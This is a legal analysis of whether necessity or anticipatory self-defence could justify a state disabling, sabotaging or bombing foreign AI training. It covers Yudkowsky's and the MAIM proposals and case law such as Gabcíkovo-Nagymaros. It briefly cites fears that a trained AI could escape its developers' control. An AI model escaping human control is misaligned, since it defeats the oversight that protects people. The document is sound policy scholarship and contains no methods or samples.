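# Necessity and anticipatory self-defence as justifications for stopping dangerous AI training

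## What would a state have to justify if it stopped another state's AI training?

A state may plead necessity or anticipatory self-defence to justify conduct that international law would otherwise forbid. Necessity is the claim that breaching an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Anticipatory self-defence is the claim that the state used force because an armed attack on it was imminent. Governments and courts have considered these pleas in disputes about a steamboat, a river dam and a nuclear reactor. Some writers on AI risk now want states to be ready to stop dangerous AI training abroad, which would require one plea or the other. Dangerous training here means training a system that the intervening state believes could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

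Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model's abilities, by running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips sit in data centres, each of which has a physical location, a power supply and a government responsible for the territory it is on. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States, so an attack on a data centre is no longer hypothetical. In this report, the acting state is the one that stops the training, and the target state is the one on whose territory the training takes place. The target state need not be the developer, which may well be a private company.

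### The proposals and their critics

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs and a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not joined the agreement, and should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium. He later explained that he meant force by governments enforcing an international agreement, not violence by individuals. A more recent draft agreement has a clause on such "protective actions". Yudkowsky's proposal rests on his belief that a sufficiently capable AI built with present methods would kill everyone, including its makers, whichever country it was trained in.

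Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, reached a related position from deterrence theory in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds human ability in virtually all tasks that matter strategically, before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The responses they describe escalate from espionage and covert sabotage of training runs to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres.

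*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that readers have confused two conclusions in that paper. The first is a forecast that the United States will not develop superintelligence alone, because rivals will threaten sabotage or carry it out. The second is advice that well-meaning people should help bring about a standoff in which the United States and China advance slowly together under that threat, because this is the safest likely path. The forecast could come true whether or not sabotage is lawful, but the advice is harder to separate from the law, since anyone who recommends a standing practice of sabotage ought to be able to explain how a government could defend it in public.

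Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, examines US rivalry with China in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security published on 27 August. He assumes, rather than predicts, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists, and works out the choices Washington and Beijing would face. One of his nine recommendations is that American officials rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how they would intervene to keep China from building AGI. The measures he considers include bombing. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions" and reports his view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According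 to the French report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war. At an online event in early September, he urged the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

Most of the criticism so far has been strategic. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on sabotage before any harm has occurred, so the acting state has to judge when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats this as the scheme's critical vulnerability. A missile launch is visible from space, but a training run that will cross a dangerous threshold looks much like one that will not. A state could therefore act too late, or wreck a harmless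 project and start a war over it. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, raised the risk of hitting a harmless project in response to Stokes's proposal, calling it reckless to strike data centres for what they might or might not do in future. A strike also does not remove the knowledge of how to train the system, so it may only delay the project.

Some doubt the premise that the race is destabilising. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contends that faster development could enhance strategic stability. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, in a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, judge a preventive attack unlikely, though not impossible. That seems right for open bombing. A leader would have to believe that AGI was about to shift the balance of power sharply,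 that a strike would delay it long enough to matter, and that the target state would not retaliate in kind. A leader could decide on covert measures more easily. The legal question would matter even if no state ever attacked, because deterrence relies on threats, and the law covers threats too.

### What each measure might breach

A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop and repair the injury. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility (the ILC articles). The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. Conduct attributable to a state includes the acts of its soldiers and spies, and also those of a private firm acting on its instructions. If a government orders a chip-maker to switch off a foreign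 customer's hardware, the shutdown legally counts as the government's own act.

The Commission then lists six circumstances that excuse a state from responsibility for an act that would otherwise breach its obligations, namely consent, self-defence, countermeasures, *force majeure*, distress and necessity. The target state's consent would be enough to justify the operation, and a state alarmed by a company on its own soil might well give it. *Force majeure* and distress do not fit a deliberate operation against a data centre. *Force majeure* covers a state that could not physically have complied, and distress covers an official saving lives in his or her care, such as a pilot who lands without permission in a storm.

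Countermeasures are a more promising justification, but they fail because they must respond to a breach by the other state. Stokes relies on something like them when he argues that China's own alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify the United States in stealing Chinese AGI technology. But no general rule of international law forbids a state to train a powerful AI, or to let a company train one. The acting state might argue that the target state had neglected its duty not to let its territory be used to harm others, which is a respectable argument once harm has occurred but a weak one before then. Countermeasures also may not involve force. That leaves self-defence and necessity, and the choice between them depends first on what the acting state did.

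Remote disabling means stopping chips or a data centre from working, from a distance and without physically destroying them. It might breach a treaty, such as a trade agreement in which the acting state promised to let its firms supply the goods or services it cuts off. It might also breach the target state's sovereignty, its exclusive authority over what happens on its territory. States disagree about how far sovereignty protects computers. France holds that a foreign state's unauthorised entry into French systems can by itself breach sovereignty. The British government has maintained since 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty exists for cyber operations, and that the first legal limit on them is the ban on intervention.

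The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that interference in another state is a prohibited intervention if it is coercive and bears on a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system. Whether to develop advanced AI seems to be such a matter, at least until a state signs a treaty on the subject. It is less clear whether disabling a data centre is coercive, because it takes away the target government's choice without pressing it to change its mind. Some lawyers count that as coercion, while others require some kind of demand. Either way, most governments would not call a shutdown without physical damage a use of force, though France has declined to rule that out.

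Sabotage that causes physical damage falls under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Covert attacks can also breach it. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had used force through covert attacks on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations. The Court held in 1996 that the Charter's rules apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon, so malicious code that wrecks machinery is legally close to a bomb that does the same. The usual example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran before its discovery in 2010. Covert tampering that spoils a training run but leaves the machines intact is legally in the same category as remote disabling, even though the strategists call it sabotage too.

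A military strike on a data centre breaches Article 2(4) unless an exception applies. Few lawyers accept the argument, sometimes made by defenders of limited raids, that a raid which takes no land and topples no government is not force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of a state and so falls outside the article. The article also covers force used in any other manner inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations, and the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists bombardment of another state's territory. A strike of any size would probably also be an armed attack, the graver form of force that triggers the right of self-defence under Article 51, so the target state could lawfully respond with force if the acting state's justification failed.

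Apart from self-defence, the Charter allows force only when the Security Council authorises it against a threat to the peace. China and the United States can each veto that authorisation, so this exception has almost no practical use in the case that most of these writers discuss.

Strategists have paid too little attention to the legality of threats. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that declaring a readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if using that force would be unlawful. MAIM depends on rivals knowing in advance that they will face sabotage or strikes, and Yudkowsky's proposal depends on states announcing that they will bomb data centres. Either policy might put a government in breach of Article 2(4) before it acted, unless the action it threatened would be lawful.

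### A right to use force, or an excuse for a breach

Self-defence is a right, so a state that stays within its limits does not violate Article 2(4). Its allies may join in, and the attacker has no right to fight back against lawful self-defence. The defender owes the attacker nothing for the damage that lawful force causes. However, the defender must report to the Security Council, use only necessary and proportionate force and, most importantly, point to an armed attack.

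The classic test for using force before an attack is the Caroline formula of 1841, which requires a necessity of self-defence that is instant, overwhelming and leaves no choice of means. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write of "preventive" sabotage, and Stokes discusses preventive strikes. Their wording is unhelpful because lawyers use "preventive self-defence" for force against a threat that may mature later, with no attack imminent, and this form of self-defence has the least support in law.

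A state that pleads necessity, unlike one that pleads self-defence, admits at least for the sake of argument that it did not meet its obligation, and asks to be relieved of responsibility. The International Court of Justice has treated the obligation as remaining in force throughout, so a successful plea does not turn the conduct into compliance. The state must comply again as soon as the peril has passed, and it may still have to compensate the target state. The International Law Commission listed both self-defence and necessity as circumstances that preclude wrongfulness. The British lawyer Vaughan Lowe objected in 1999 that this blurs a useful distinction. He would rather call pleas such as necessity excuses, which relieve the actor of responsibility but leave the act wrongful. The label matters to a target state, which will want to know whether the law regards it as the victim of a wrong.

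A government would plead necessity rather than self-defence chiefly because necessity requires no attacker. The peril can come from a storm, an accident or an epidemic, and the state that suffers the breach may be blameless. Necessity best suits remote disabling that falls short of force, because the acting state then needs no exception to Article 2(4) and has only to answer a charge that it broke a treaty or infringed sovereignty. A government that has bombed a data centre will plead self-defence instead, since lawyers dispute whether necessity can excuse any use of force. Destructive sabotage fits neither plea well, because it is forceful enough to need self-defence but the danger behind it may involve no attacker. In practice the saboteur may plead nothing, since a state can hardly justify an act it denies, and no state has formally claimed responsibility for Stuxnet.

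### A weapon, or an escape

The acting state's justification depends as much on what it fears as on what it does. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give two reasons why a rival's project endangers everyone else. The rival may lose control of its AI, which puts all states at risk, or it may keep control and hold a weapon that threatens the survival of its peers. Either is a motive for sabotage, so the difference doesn't matter for their purposes, but it may matter in law.

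Suppose the target state intends to use the finished system against the acting state, say to disable its nuclear forces. The acting state can then point to a potential attacker with hostile intent, so the language of self-defence at least applies. But training a system comes some time before using it, and states constantly build weapons without that counting as an attack. The *Nicaragua* judgment held that international law does not limit a state's armaments, apart from limits the state has itself accepted.

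Now suppose that the developer wants only a profitable product, and the system escapes its control without anyone intending an attack. The target state's own population would be among the first in danger, and its government may sincerely believe the training is safe. It is hard to call this an armed attack by the target state, however many people might die. It looks more like a dam failure or a reactor accident, the kind of peril that the plea of necessity is meant to cover. This is the danger Yudkowsky fears most, and he would accept airstrikes to prevent it, but necessity is the plea least likely to justify them.

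A state's fear of falling behind a rival fits neither plea. Stokes thinks AGI could alter the balance of power in five ways: new military capability, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, faster economic growth, influence over the global information environment, and downstream political effects. A government might mind the last three a great deal, but losing a lead is not an armed attack, and a state that bombed a data centre to keep its economy ahead would have no recognised justification. Motives in a real crisis would be mixed, and the acting state might not know whether it faced a weapon, a potential accident or merely a competitor. It would still have to choose a plea and produce evidence of the danger that plea requires.

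## What does the plea of necessity require, and why did Hungary's fail?

A government that pleads necessity has to satisfy every condition in Article 25 of the ILC articles, and few have managed it. Most of what lawyers know about applying Article 25 comes from the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube in which Hungary pleaded necessity and lost.

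Under the first paragraph of Article 25, a state may not invoke necessity unless its act was "the only way" to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The act must also not "seriously impair an essential interest" of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The second paragraph rules out the plea if the obligation excludes it, or if the state has "contributed to the situation of necessity".

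The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary that it worded the article negatively, as a prohibition with exceptions, to stress how rarely the plea should succeed and to guard against abuse. The classic abuse, in its view, was Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914, which the German chancellor defended in the Reichstag with the words "necessity knows no law".

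A state that pleads necessity must prove that it meets every condition, and it is not the sole judge of whether it does. Manton (2016) points out in *Necessity in International Law*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that a government will inevitably judge its own position first, but a tribunal that later hears the case can overrule it. Without that rule, the plea would hardly be a legal one, because any government that sincerely believed itself in danger could release itself from its obligations.

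### The conditions

The Commission declined to define an essential interest, because what counts depends on the circumstances. Roberto Ago, who drafted the first version of the article for the Commission in 1980, gave examples, including a state's political or economic survival, its essential services, internal peace, the survival of part of its population and the environment of its territory. A state can therefore plead necessity even when its existence is not at stake. But the interest has to belong to the country, not just to the people who govern it. In *Von Pezold v. Zimbabwe* (2015), the arbitrators found no threat to an essential interest, because invasions of farms by settlers and war veterans had threatened only the political survival of a president and government who relied on those groups for support. Manton doubts that tribunals can do much more than enforce outer limits like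 this one, since they are badly placed to tell a state what matters most to it.

The 2001 text also lets a state act to protect an essential interest of the international community as a whole, which Ago's version did not. James Crawford, who oversaw the completion of the articles, later acknowledged that this was a "progressive development", meaning a proposal that goes beyond existing law. Little state practice supports it so far.

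According to the International Law Commission, the peril must exist objectively and be close as well as grave. A state's fear that something might happen is not enough. The Commission accepts that experts will often disagree about environmental risks or the safety of large structures. Some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

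Gravity is a separate test from the importance of the interest, though tribunals have tended to merge the two. The *Russian Indemnity* arbitration of 1912 shows the difference. The Ottoman Empire had fallen behind on a war indemnity owed to Russia, and blamed insurrections and the state of its finances. The tribunal accepted that the empire had been in very serious financial difficulty, but thought it an exaggeration to claim that paying Russia about six million francs would have endangered the empire, which had been borrowing at favourable rates in the same period. The empire's solvency was plainly an essential interest, but paying this debt would not have gravely threatened it.

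Many pleas fail the requirement that the act be the only way to protect the interest. The plea is defeated if any other lawful means was available, even a more expensive or less convenient one. Such means include cooperation with other states or through an international organisation, so a state worried about a fishery should first try the regional body that manages it. If breaching the obligation is the only way, the state may still do no more than is strictly necessary.

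The state must then weigh its own interest against the interests it harms. The International Law Commission requires the protected interest to outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment, not just in the acting state's view, so a state cannot save its own water supply by ruining its neighbour's.

A state cannot plead necessity for breaching certain obligations, because states designed them for emergencies. Some treaties on the conduct of war exclude the plea expressly. Other treaties exclude it by implication, and Manton puts the main human rights treaties in this group. They let a government suspend some rights in a public emergency, on stated terms and under international supervision, and he argues that a government that fails to meet those terms should not be able to plead necessity under Article 25 instead. Under Article 26, no plea can excuse the breach of a peremptory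 norm, a rule from which no state may depart. This is the main obstacle to pleading necessity for a use of force.

Finally, the state must not have contributed substantially to the situation. An incidental or peripheral contribution does not count. The rule is still stricter than the one for distress or *force majeure*. A state loses those pleas only if the emergency is due to its own conduct, whereas it can lose necessity by having helped to cause an emergency that also had other causes.

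### The dams on the Danube

In September 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a joint system of dams and locks on the roughly 200-kilometre stretch of the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. They wanted hydroelectric power, better navigation and protection from floods, and agreed to share the costs and the electricity equally. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would create a reservoir of 60 square kilometres and send most of the river down a bypass canal to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo, in Czechoslovakia. Further downstream, Hungary would build a second dam and a smaller power station at Nagymaros.

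The two halves depended on each other because the planners meant to run Gabčíkovo mainly in "peak mode". Its operators would hold water back in the reservoir and release it through the turbines twice a day, when electricity demand was highest. The Nagymaros dam would then even out the surges. Under the treaty, the works formed a "single and indivisible" system.

Construction started in 1978. In 1983 Hungary asked to slow it down, mainly for economic reasons, and in February 1989 the two governments agreed to speed it up by fifteen months. By that spring the Gabčíkovo half was well advanced, with the Dunakiliti dam 90 per cent complete. At Nagymaros little had been built except dykes and a temporary dam to keep the site dry. Public and scientific opposition had grown in both countries, especially in Hungary, where the political order was changing fast.

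On 13 May 1989, three months after agreeing to speed up the project, the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros until it had further studies. In June it assured Czechoslovakia that it would still finish its share of the Gabčíkovo works on time. In July it suspended work at Dunakiliti too, and on 27 October it abandoned Nagymaros.

The treaty did not allow one party to stop work by itself, and Hungary did not argue that it did. Instead, it pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". Upstream, the plan would normally have left only 50 cubic metres of water a second in the old bed of the Danube, apart from the water supplied to its side-arms. Hungary predicted that groundwater would sink across the Szigetköz, the plain on its side of the river. It also predicted that algae would choke the reservoir and that the plants and animals of the floodplain would die out. It feared that the dam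 at Nagymaros would erode the riverbed downstream and damage the wells that provided two-thirds of Budapest's water.

Slovakia, which took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia dissolved in 1993, replied that Hungary had exaggerated the danger. It conceded that ecological problems could have arisen but thought engineers could have remedied most of them. It added that the two governments had never settled how far they would run Gabčíkovo in peak mode. They had changed the plans before, it argued, and could have done so again, for instance by leaving more water in the old riverbed.

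By the time the two states agreed to go to court, Czechoslovakia had dammed the Danube on its own territory and diverted more than four-fifths of the water into the canal. Each side filed a large amount of scientific evidence, and the judges toured the river in April 1997. A few years later, Crawford, who had been one of Hungary's counsel, oversaw the final text of the article on necessity, under which Hungary's plea had failed.

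### Why the Court rejected Hungary's plea

Both sides accepted the Commission's 1980 draft as the test, and its conditions were nearly the same as Article 25's. The International Court of Justice held in paragraphs 51 and 52 of its judgment that these conditions reflect customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It stressed that a state may rely on necessity only in exceptional cases, must meet all the conditions, and does not decide alone whether it has met them.

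Hungary met the requirement of an essential interest. The judges had "no difficulty" in accepting that the region's natural environment was one. They repeated their statement from the year before that the environment is the living space and the health of human beings, including those not yet born. Since that 1997 judgment, a state has been able to plead necessity without showing a threat to its existence, army or treasury.

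The Court found that Hungary had not established a peril. Throughout 1989 Hungary had asked for new studies because it was uncertain what the dams would do, and the Court reasoned that uncertainty, however serious, could not by itself establish that a peril existed. A peril is a risk of damage, so a state need not wait for the damage to occur. But it must have established the risk by the time it acts, and "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" is not enough. The judges did not decide whose scientists were right because this reasoning made it unnecessary.

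The Court considered the two sites separately. At Nagymaros, the dangers from the reservoir upstream were long-term and uncertain. They depended largely on how intensively the two states would run the system in peak mode, and the states had not yet agreed final rules for that. The threat to Budapest's wells looked more serious and more pressing. However, before 1980, digging for building materials had already deepened the riverbed there to the level the treaty required. Much of the harm Hungary attributed to the dam had therefore happened years earlier, for another reason.

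In paragraph 56 the International Court of Justice turned to the Gabčíkovo sector, where Hungary feared slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that nobody could make a trustworthy forecast without at least five years of monitoring after the completion of Gabčíkovo. On that view, Hungary could have proved the danger only by finishing the project and observing the effects. The same committee had judged the risk of building the whole system as planned to be unacceptable because too little was known about it. The Court treated this lack of knowledge as evidence that Hungary had not established a peril, though a cautious government might well see it as a reason to stop.

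The Court concluded that the alleged peril, however grave, would have been difficult to see as "sufficiently certain and therefore 'imminent' in 1989". It treated gravity and certainty as separate requirements, so the seriousness of the harm did not reduce the certainty that Hungary had to show. An insurer or an engineer, by contrast, would normally multiply the size of a loss by its probability, so that even a small chance of an enormous loss justifies expensive precautions.

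Hungary also had other ways to protect itself. It could have regularly added gravel to the river below Nagymaros to offset the erosion, and it could have treated river water to supply Budapest. Both sides acknowledged that treatment would have cost more, but the Court held that the extra cost was not decisive. In the Gabčíkovo sector, the Dunakiliti dam was in Hungary, so Hungary could have built works to regulate how much water reached the old riverbed. The treaty also allowed Hungary to take extra water in return for a smaller share of the electricity.

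Negotiations were also under way and might have produced a revised project or later deadlines. Three days after Hungary abandoned Nagymaros, Czechoslovakia offered to limit or exclude peak operation and to allow fifteen more months for construction there so that Hungary could study the ecological questions. The condition was that Hungary immediately start preparing to close the riverbed at Dunakiliti. Hungary had reason to dislike those terms, but while it still had an offer to discuss, it could hardly show that it had only one option.

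The last ground was Hungary's own conduct. It had signed the treaty in 1977 after a great many technical studies, asked for slower work in 1983 and faster work in February 1989, and then stopped work that May. The judges inferred from this that Hungary had helped, "by act or omission", to bring about any state of necessity that existed, and so could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved it. This is the least convincing part of the judgment. Hungary argued that the early studies had been inadequate and that scientific knowledge had since advanced. If signing a treaty and later learning more about its dangers counts as contributing to the emergency, few states could ever plead necessity against a treaty they had freely made. The changes of pace are better evidence against Hungary, because it is hard to explain why work it wanted sped up in February was an emergency by May.

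Because the plea had already failed, the Court did not decide whether Hungary met one remaining condition, that it had not seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia (para. 58). The Court went on to find that both states had failed to comply with the treaty, which remained in force, and told them to resume negotiations.

### When can a distant danger be imminent?

In paragraph 54 of the judgment, the International Court of Justice defined imminence as "immediacy" or "proximity", which goes far beyond possibility. It added that a peril that will appear only in the long term may still be imminent, once the evidence establishes that its realisation, "however far off it might be", is "not thereby any less certain and inevitable". This passage matters more for future cases than it did for Hungary. The International Law Commission quoted it in its commentary four years later, so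 it is now part of the standard account of Article 25.

Suppose a chemical is seeping towards an aquifer, and geologists can show that it will poison the water in thirty years unless someone acts now. The danger isn't imminent in the ordinary sense of the word, but it could be under paragraph 54, because the geologists have removed the doubt about whether it will happen.

Manton thinks the Court contradicted itself within a few sentences, because a danger decades away is the opposite of an immediate one. He argues that the judges in fact replaced imminence with likelihood. On his reading, a state can still more easily show that a harm is likely if it is about to occur. The state can also more easily show that no other response is available, since a government with thirty years usually has time to negotiate.

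His more serious objection is to the level of likelihood required. Hardly any scientific forecast is certain, and the Court dismissed Hungary's evidence as uncertain without asking how uncertain it was. Nor did the Court mention the precautionary principle, which governments had endorsed at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. Under that principle, when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The omission is odd, because elsewhere in the judgment the Court called for vigilance and prevention on the ground that environmental damage is often irreversible. Still, the principle would not have made Hungary's plea succeed. Its legal status is disputed, the Rio declaration is not binding, and Hungary acted three years before the declaration was adopted.

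The Commission's own test is milder, since it requires only that reasonably available evidence clearly establish the peril. The Commission did not explain how this fits with the words "certain and inevitable", which it quotes with approval one paragraph earlier. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to require more certainty the more distant the danger is, so that a state may leave some doubt about how a near danger will unfold but almost none about a distant one. Neither text allows the gravity of a danger to make up for its uncertainty or distance.

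### Fur seals, a trawler, a wall and a financial crisis

The other well-known cases are fewer and weaker than one might expect for a rule the Court calls customary. In one of them, unrestricted hunting on the high seas threatened to exterminate a population of fur seals. No state had jurisdiction over the area and no treaty regulated it. With the hunting season approaching, Russia banned sealing within ten nautical miles of its coast and within thirty nautical miles of the Commander Islands. In February 1893 its foreign minister wrote to the British ambassador about the "absolute necessity of immediate provisional measures" and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement. The International Law Commission presents this as an early plea of necessity to protect the environment.

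In *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (American Journal of International Law, 2012), Sloane doubts that the Russian minister's argument was a plea of necessity at all. Russia had already seized British sealing ships well outside its waters, and the minister compared those seizures to *force majeure* and self-defence. He used the word "necessity", but there is no evidence that either government understood it as a legal claim. Britain eventually accepted the Russian zones, but only for the future.

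The same doubt applies to the Estai, a Spanish fishing ship that Canadian authorities boarded and seized on the high seas in March 1995, about 245 miles from the Canadian coast. Canada maintained that the arrest was necessary to stop Spanish crews from overfishing Greenland halibut. Spain answered that the arrest violated the treaty under which both sides managed the fishery. Sloane thinks Canada was not pleading necessity, because it did not accept that it had done anything that needed an excuse. No court ruled on the seizure, because Canada had excluded disputes about such measures when it accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In April 1995 Canada agreed to release the ship and stop applying its rules to Spanish and Portuguese vessels, and each side reserved its legal position.

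The Court returned to necessity in 2004, in its advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. It was not convinced that a wall along the chosen route was the only means of protecting Israel from the attacks that Israel cited to justify it. Failure to meet this condition was also one reason Hungary's plea failed. The Court also raised the question of whether a state can plead necessity when the treaties involved have their own emergency provisions, but did not answer it. Manton regards this as a missed opportunity and thinks the Court had strong grounds to answer no.

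Argentina's financial crisis of 2001 and 2002 was a harder test of the plea. The country made what was then the largest sovereign default in history. Urban unemployment reached 25 per cent, more than half the population fell below the poverty line, and five presidents held office in ten days. The government's emergency measures cut the income of foreign-owned utilities, whose investors claimed damages under investment treaties. Argentina pleaded necessity, and the tribunals reached opposite results on much the same facts.

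Three tribunals rejected Argentina's plea, in the *CMS* award of 2005 and the *Enron* and *Sempra* awards of 2007. The *CMS* tribunal thought the crisis severe but short of total economic collapse. The *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals objected that it had not threatened the state's existence. All three also held that Argentina could have chosen other policies and that its own economic management had contributed to the crisis. The *LG&E* tribunal, in 2006, held that an essential interest need not concern the state's existence, and excused Argentina for about seventeen months of the crisis.

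The three-to-one count is weaker evidence than it seems. The same arbitrator, Francisco Orrego Vicuña, presided over *CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra*. Review committees annulled the *Enron* and *Sempra* awards in 2010, *Enron* partly because the tribunal had not properly applied the conditions of necessity. *LG&E* was only a qualified success for the plea, because the arbitrators relied mainly on an emergency clause in the treaty between Argentina and the United States, and used Article 25 as support.

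The *LG&E* tribunal was surely right about the meaning of an essential interest. Article 25 does not require a threat to the state's very existence, and the International Court of Justice had rejected that test when it accepted Hungary's concern for a floodplain. The other two grounds are harder to dismiss. A government in an economic crisis always has more than one policy to choose from, and its past policies have always contributed to the crisis. If that is enough to defeat the plea, no government could ever use it for an economic crisis. Manton criticises tribunals for reading these two conditions so strictly that the plea becomes practically useless.

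### Does the plea invite abuse?

Sloane reads the same material differently, arguing that Article 25 largely invented a new rule rather than recording existing custom. When the International Court of Justice declared the conditions customary in 1997, it cited only the Commission's draft as authority. It had not examined what states do and what they believe the law requires, which is the usual way to establish custom. In 2001 the Commission then cited the Court. The Commission had reviewed past disputes and rulings, but Sloane finds little in them to support the article as written.

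On Sloane's account, the older precedents support a much narrower doctrine, which he calls classical necessity. In 1829 Mexico detained a British ship to keep news of Mexican defences from reaching a Spanish fleet, and in 1832 Portugal took British property to feed troops putting down a rebellion. The British government's legal adviser thought both acts excusable because a nation's first duty is to preserve itself. Classical necessity covered threats to a state's security or existence, and it temporarily excused a breach without making it lawful. Sloane found no international tribunal before the twenty-first century that had upheld a plea of necessity on the merits.

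Article 25 replaced survival with the more flexible idea of an essential interest, and added a comparison between the two sides' interests. That comparison resembles the defence of necessity in some national criminal laws, which allows a person to break the law to avoid a greater evil. Sloane mainly worries that such a defence depends on institutions the international system lacks. Within a country, a legislature has ranked most of the competing values in advance, courts with compulsory jurisdiction check the defendant's choice, and the police enforce the result. A state that breaks a treaty for the greater good usually answers only to the states it has harmed.

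Manton defends the plea as a safety valve, borrowing Ago's metaphor. He argues that if states had to keep every obligation even in real emergencies, governments would break them anyway, with no conditions to restrain them. Ago had warned that if the law rejected necessity, states would stretch other doctrines to take its place. Manton also denies that the notorious abuses of the past involved this plea. Governments that invaded their neighbours in the name of self-preservation were making political claims that they would not let anyone review, and the ban on the use of force has since ruled out that justification. Unlike Sloane, he considers the plea well grounded in customary law.

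He argues that although "essential interest" is vague, the other conditions are the main limits on the plea. He compares the European Court of Human Rights, which had never, when he wrote, rejected a government's claim that an emergency threatened the life of the nation. The court instead asks whether the government's measures went further than the emergency strictly required. Similarly, a tribunal can let a state decide what it values and still examine closely whether the peril was real and whether there was another way to avert it.

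The decided cases support Manton on this point. No international court has let a state escape an obligation on a weak claim of necessity, and if anything the judges have been too strict. But they can be strict only in disputes that reach them. Hungary agreed to go to court, and Argentina had consented to arbitration in its investment treaties. Sloane's criticism is strongest for Russia and Canada, which each settled their disputes by diplomacy. Russia kept its sealing zones, Canada obtained a new agreement on conserving the fish stocks, and neither had to prove to a judge that its peril was real or that it had no other way to meet it.

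## Can necessity excuse force, or only lesser breaches?

Hungary stopped building a dam and Argentina cut the income of foreign companies, but neither used armed force on another state's territory, as a government would if it bombed a data centre abroad. Most international lawyers think necessity cannot excuse bombing a neighbour, even when a state meets all the conditions in Article 25. The article does not mention force, so they rely mainly on two passages that the International Law Commission adopted with it in 2001.

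One is Article 26, which rules out every such plea for the breach of a peremptory norm. The Commission's example is that one genocide cannot justify another. If the ban on the use of force is peremptory, a state that met every condition of Article 25 would still be responsible for a strike. Manton explains that a peremptory ban can still allow self-defence because self-defence limits what the ban covers, as do the target state's consent and Security Council authorisation. Necessity becomes relevant only after a breach, when Article 26 applies.

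In the other passage, paragraph 21 of the commentary to Article 25, the International Law Commission explained that the plea of necessity does not extend to conduct that the primary rules already regulate, and it singled out the use of force. Primary rules set out what states must do, while secondary rules, such as necessity, determine what follows from a breach. States decided in the UN Charter which emergencies justify force, and a state cannot reopen that decision by pleading necessity.

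James Crawford made the same point in 1999 about humanitarian intervention, meaning force to stop atrocities abroad. He reasoned that if the practice and legal convictions of states permit such force in some cases, there is no breach to excuse, and if they do not, the ordinary rules on force apply. A government that thinks the law should let it bomb a data centre to prevent a catastrophe would therefore have to persuade other states to accept a new exception to Article 2(4).

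### Ago's case for excusing small forcible acts

The question was more open in 1980. In an addendum to his eighth report to the International Law Commission, Roberto Ago distinguished aggression, which a peremptory norm forbids, from lesser uses of force, which the norm might not cover. The Commission adopted the distinction in its report to the United Nations General Assembly that year. It described aggression as armed force against another state's existence, territorial integrity or independent exercise of sovereignty, and held that necessity could never excuse it.

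The Commission then described some smaller acts that might not be aggression. A state might raid an armed group that was preparing to attack across the border, pursue a criminal gang, rescue people from a hostile force, or remove "a source of troubles" that threatened to spread from the neighbouring country. In all these cases, a grave and imminent danger comes from foreign territory. The government there has a duty to avert it but is unwilling or unable to, and the acting state does only what is needed to end the danger.

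Ago's view fits some cases of dangerous AI training well. Suppose a company is about to start a training run that its own government cannot or will not stop, and a neighbouring state sends a small team to wreck the building's power supply and leave. On Ago's view the raid need not be aggression, so the neighbour could at least plead necessity.

The Commission noted that Article 51 of the Charter mentions only self-defence, which might mean that the drafters implicitly ruled out a plea of necessity for any use of force. It declined to decide the point because it considered interpreting the Charter a task for other UN bodies.

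It found only one case since 1945 in which a state had relied on necessity to justify entering foreign territory by force. In 1960 Belgium sent paratroopers into the newly independent Congo and told the Security Council it had been forced to protect the lives of Belgians and other Europeans. The Congolese government called the operation aggression and accused Belgium of promoting the secession of Katanga province. The Council's members argued about the facts, but none took a position on whether necessity could in principle excuse such an operation.

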